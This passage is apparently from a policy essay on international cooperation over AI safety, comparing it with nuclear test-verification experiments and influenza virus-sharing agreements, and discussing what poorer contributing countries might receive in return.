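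AI safety knowledge is also harder to separate from capability than nuclear weapon safety knowledge is. A lock on a nuclear weapon doesn't make the explosion more powerful, although a government that trusts its locks may feel able to station weapons in more places. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. The technique can make a model safer, but it also improves the model's performance, so a country that taught it to a rival would also improve the rival's products.

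The 1988 experiment is the model for verification, which Bucknall and colleagues rate among the least risky areas for rivals to cooperate on. Inspectors might measure computing power in a data centre much as the Americans measured yield in a borehole, seeing only what they need for the measurement. However, the two governments had already agreed on a limit of 150 kilotons and wanted to know whether a test exceeded it. AI has no such limit, and computing power is a much poorer guide to what a model can do than yield is to the size of an explosion.

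Influenza virus sharing resembles AI cooperation most closely in how it divides countries. A few rich countries had the vaccine factories, and a few now have the most capable models. The others contribute material and hope to benefit. In the Network's joint tests, native speakers from many countries judged the models' answers and Kenya supplied fraud tasks, while the main agreements on access to unreleased models were between American companies and the American and British institutes. If poorer members believe that their work mainly improves other countries' products, or that it ends up with a defence ministry, they will have the same reasons to stop contributing that Indonesia had.

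They would have less power to bargain, though, because a developer can hire Swahili speakers anywhere, whereas only Indonesia could supply its strain. Records of real attacks are a closer equivalent to the virus samples, because only the affected country may have them. The South Korean banks that suffered intrusions in autumn 2026 hold evidence that American and Chinese developers could both use to repair their models. Under a bargain like the 2011 one, a government that supplied such records would have a right to early warnings and test results, and developers that used the records would have to promise something in return.

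The two cases therefore illustrate different kinds of cooperation. Two enemies exchanged an idea and measured each other's bombs because they feared the same accident, and they didn't need friendly language to do it. Many unequal countries shared influenza viruses for half a century without agreeing on what each would get in return, until a crisis made it obvious who would get the medicine. WHO's members then needed more than four years to agree on terms. Governments that want warnings about dangerous AI from countries with no models of their own could settle what those countries will receive before an emergency makes the warnings valuable.
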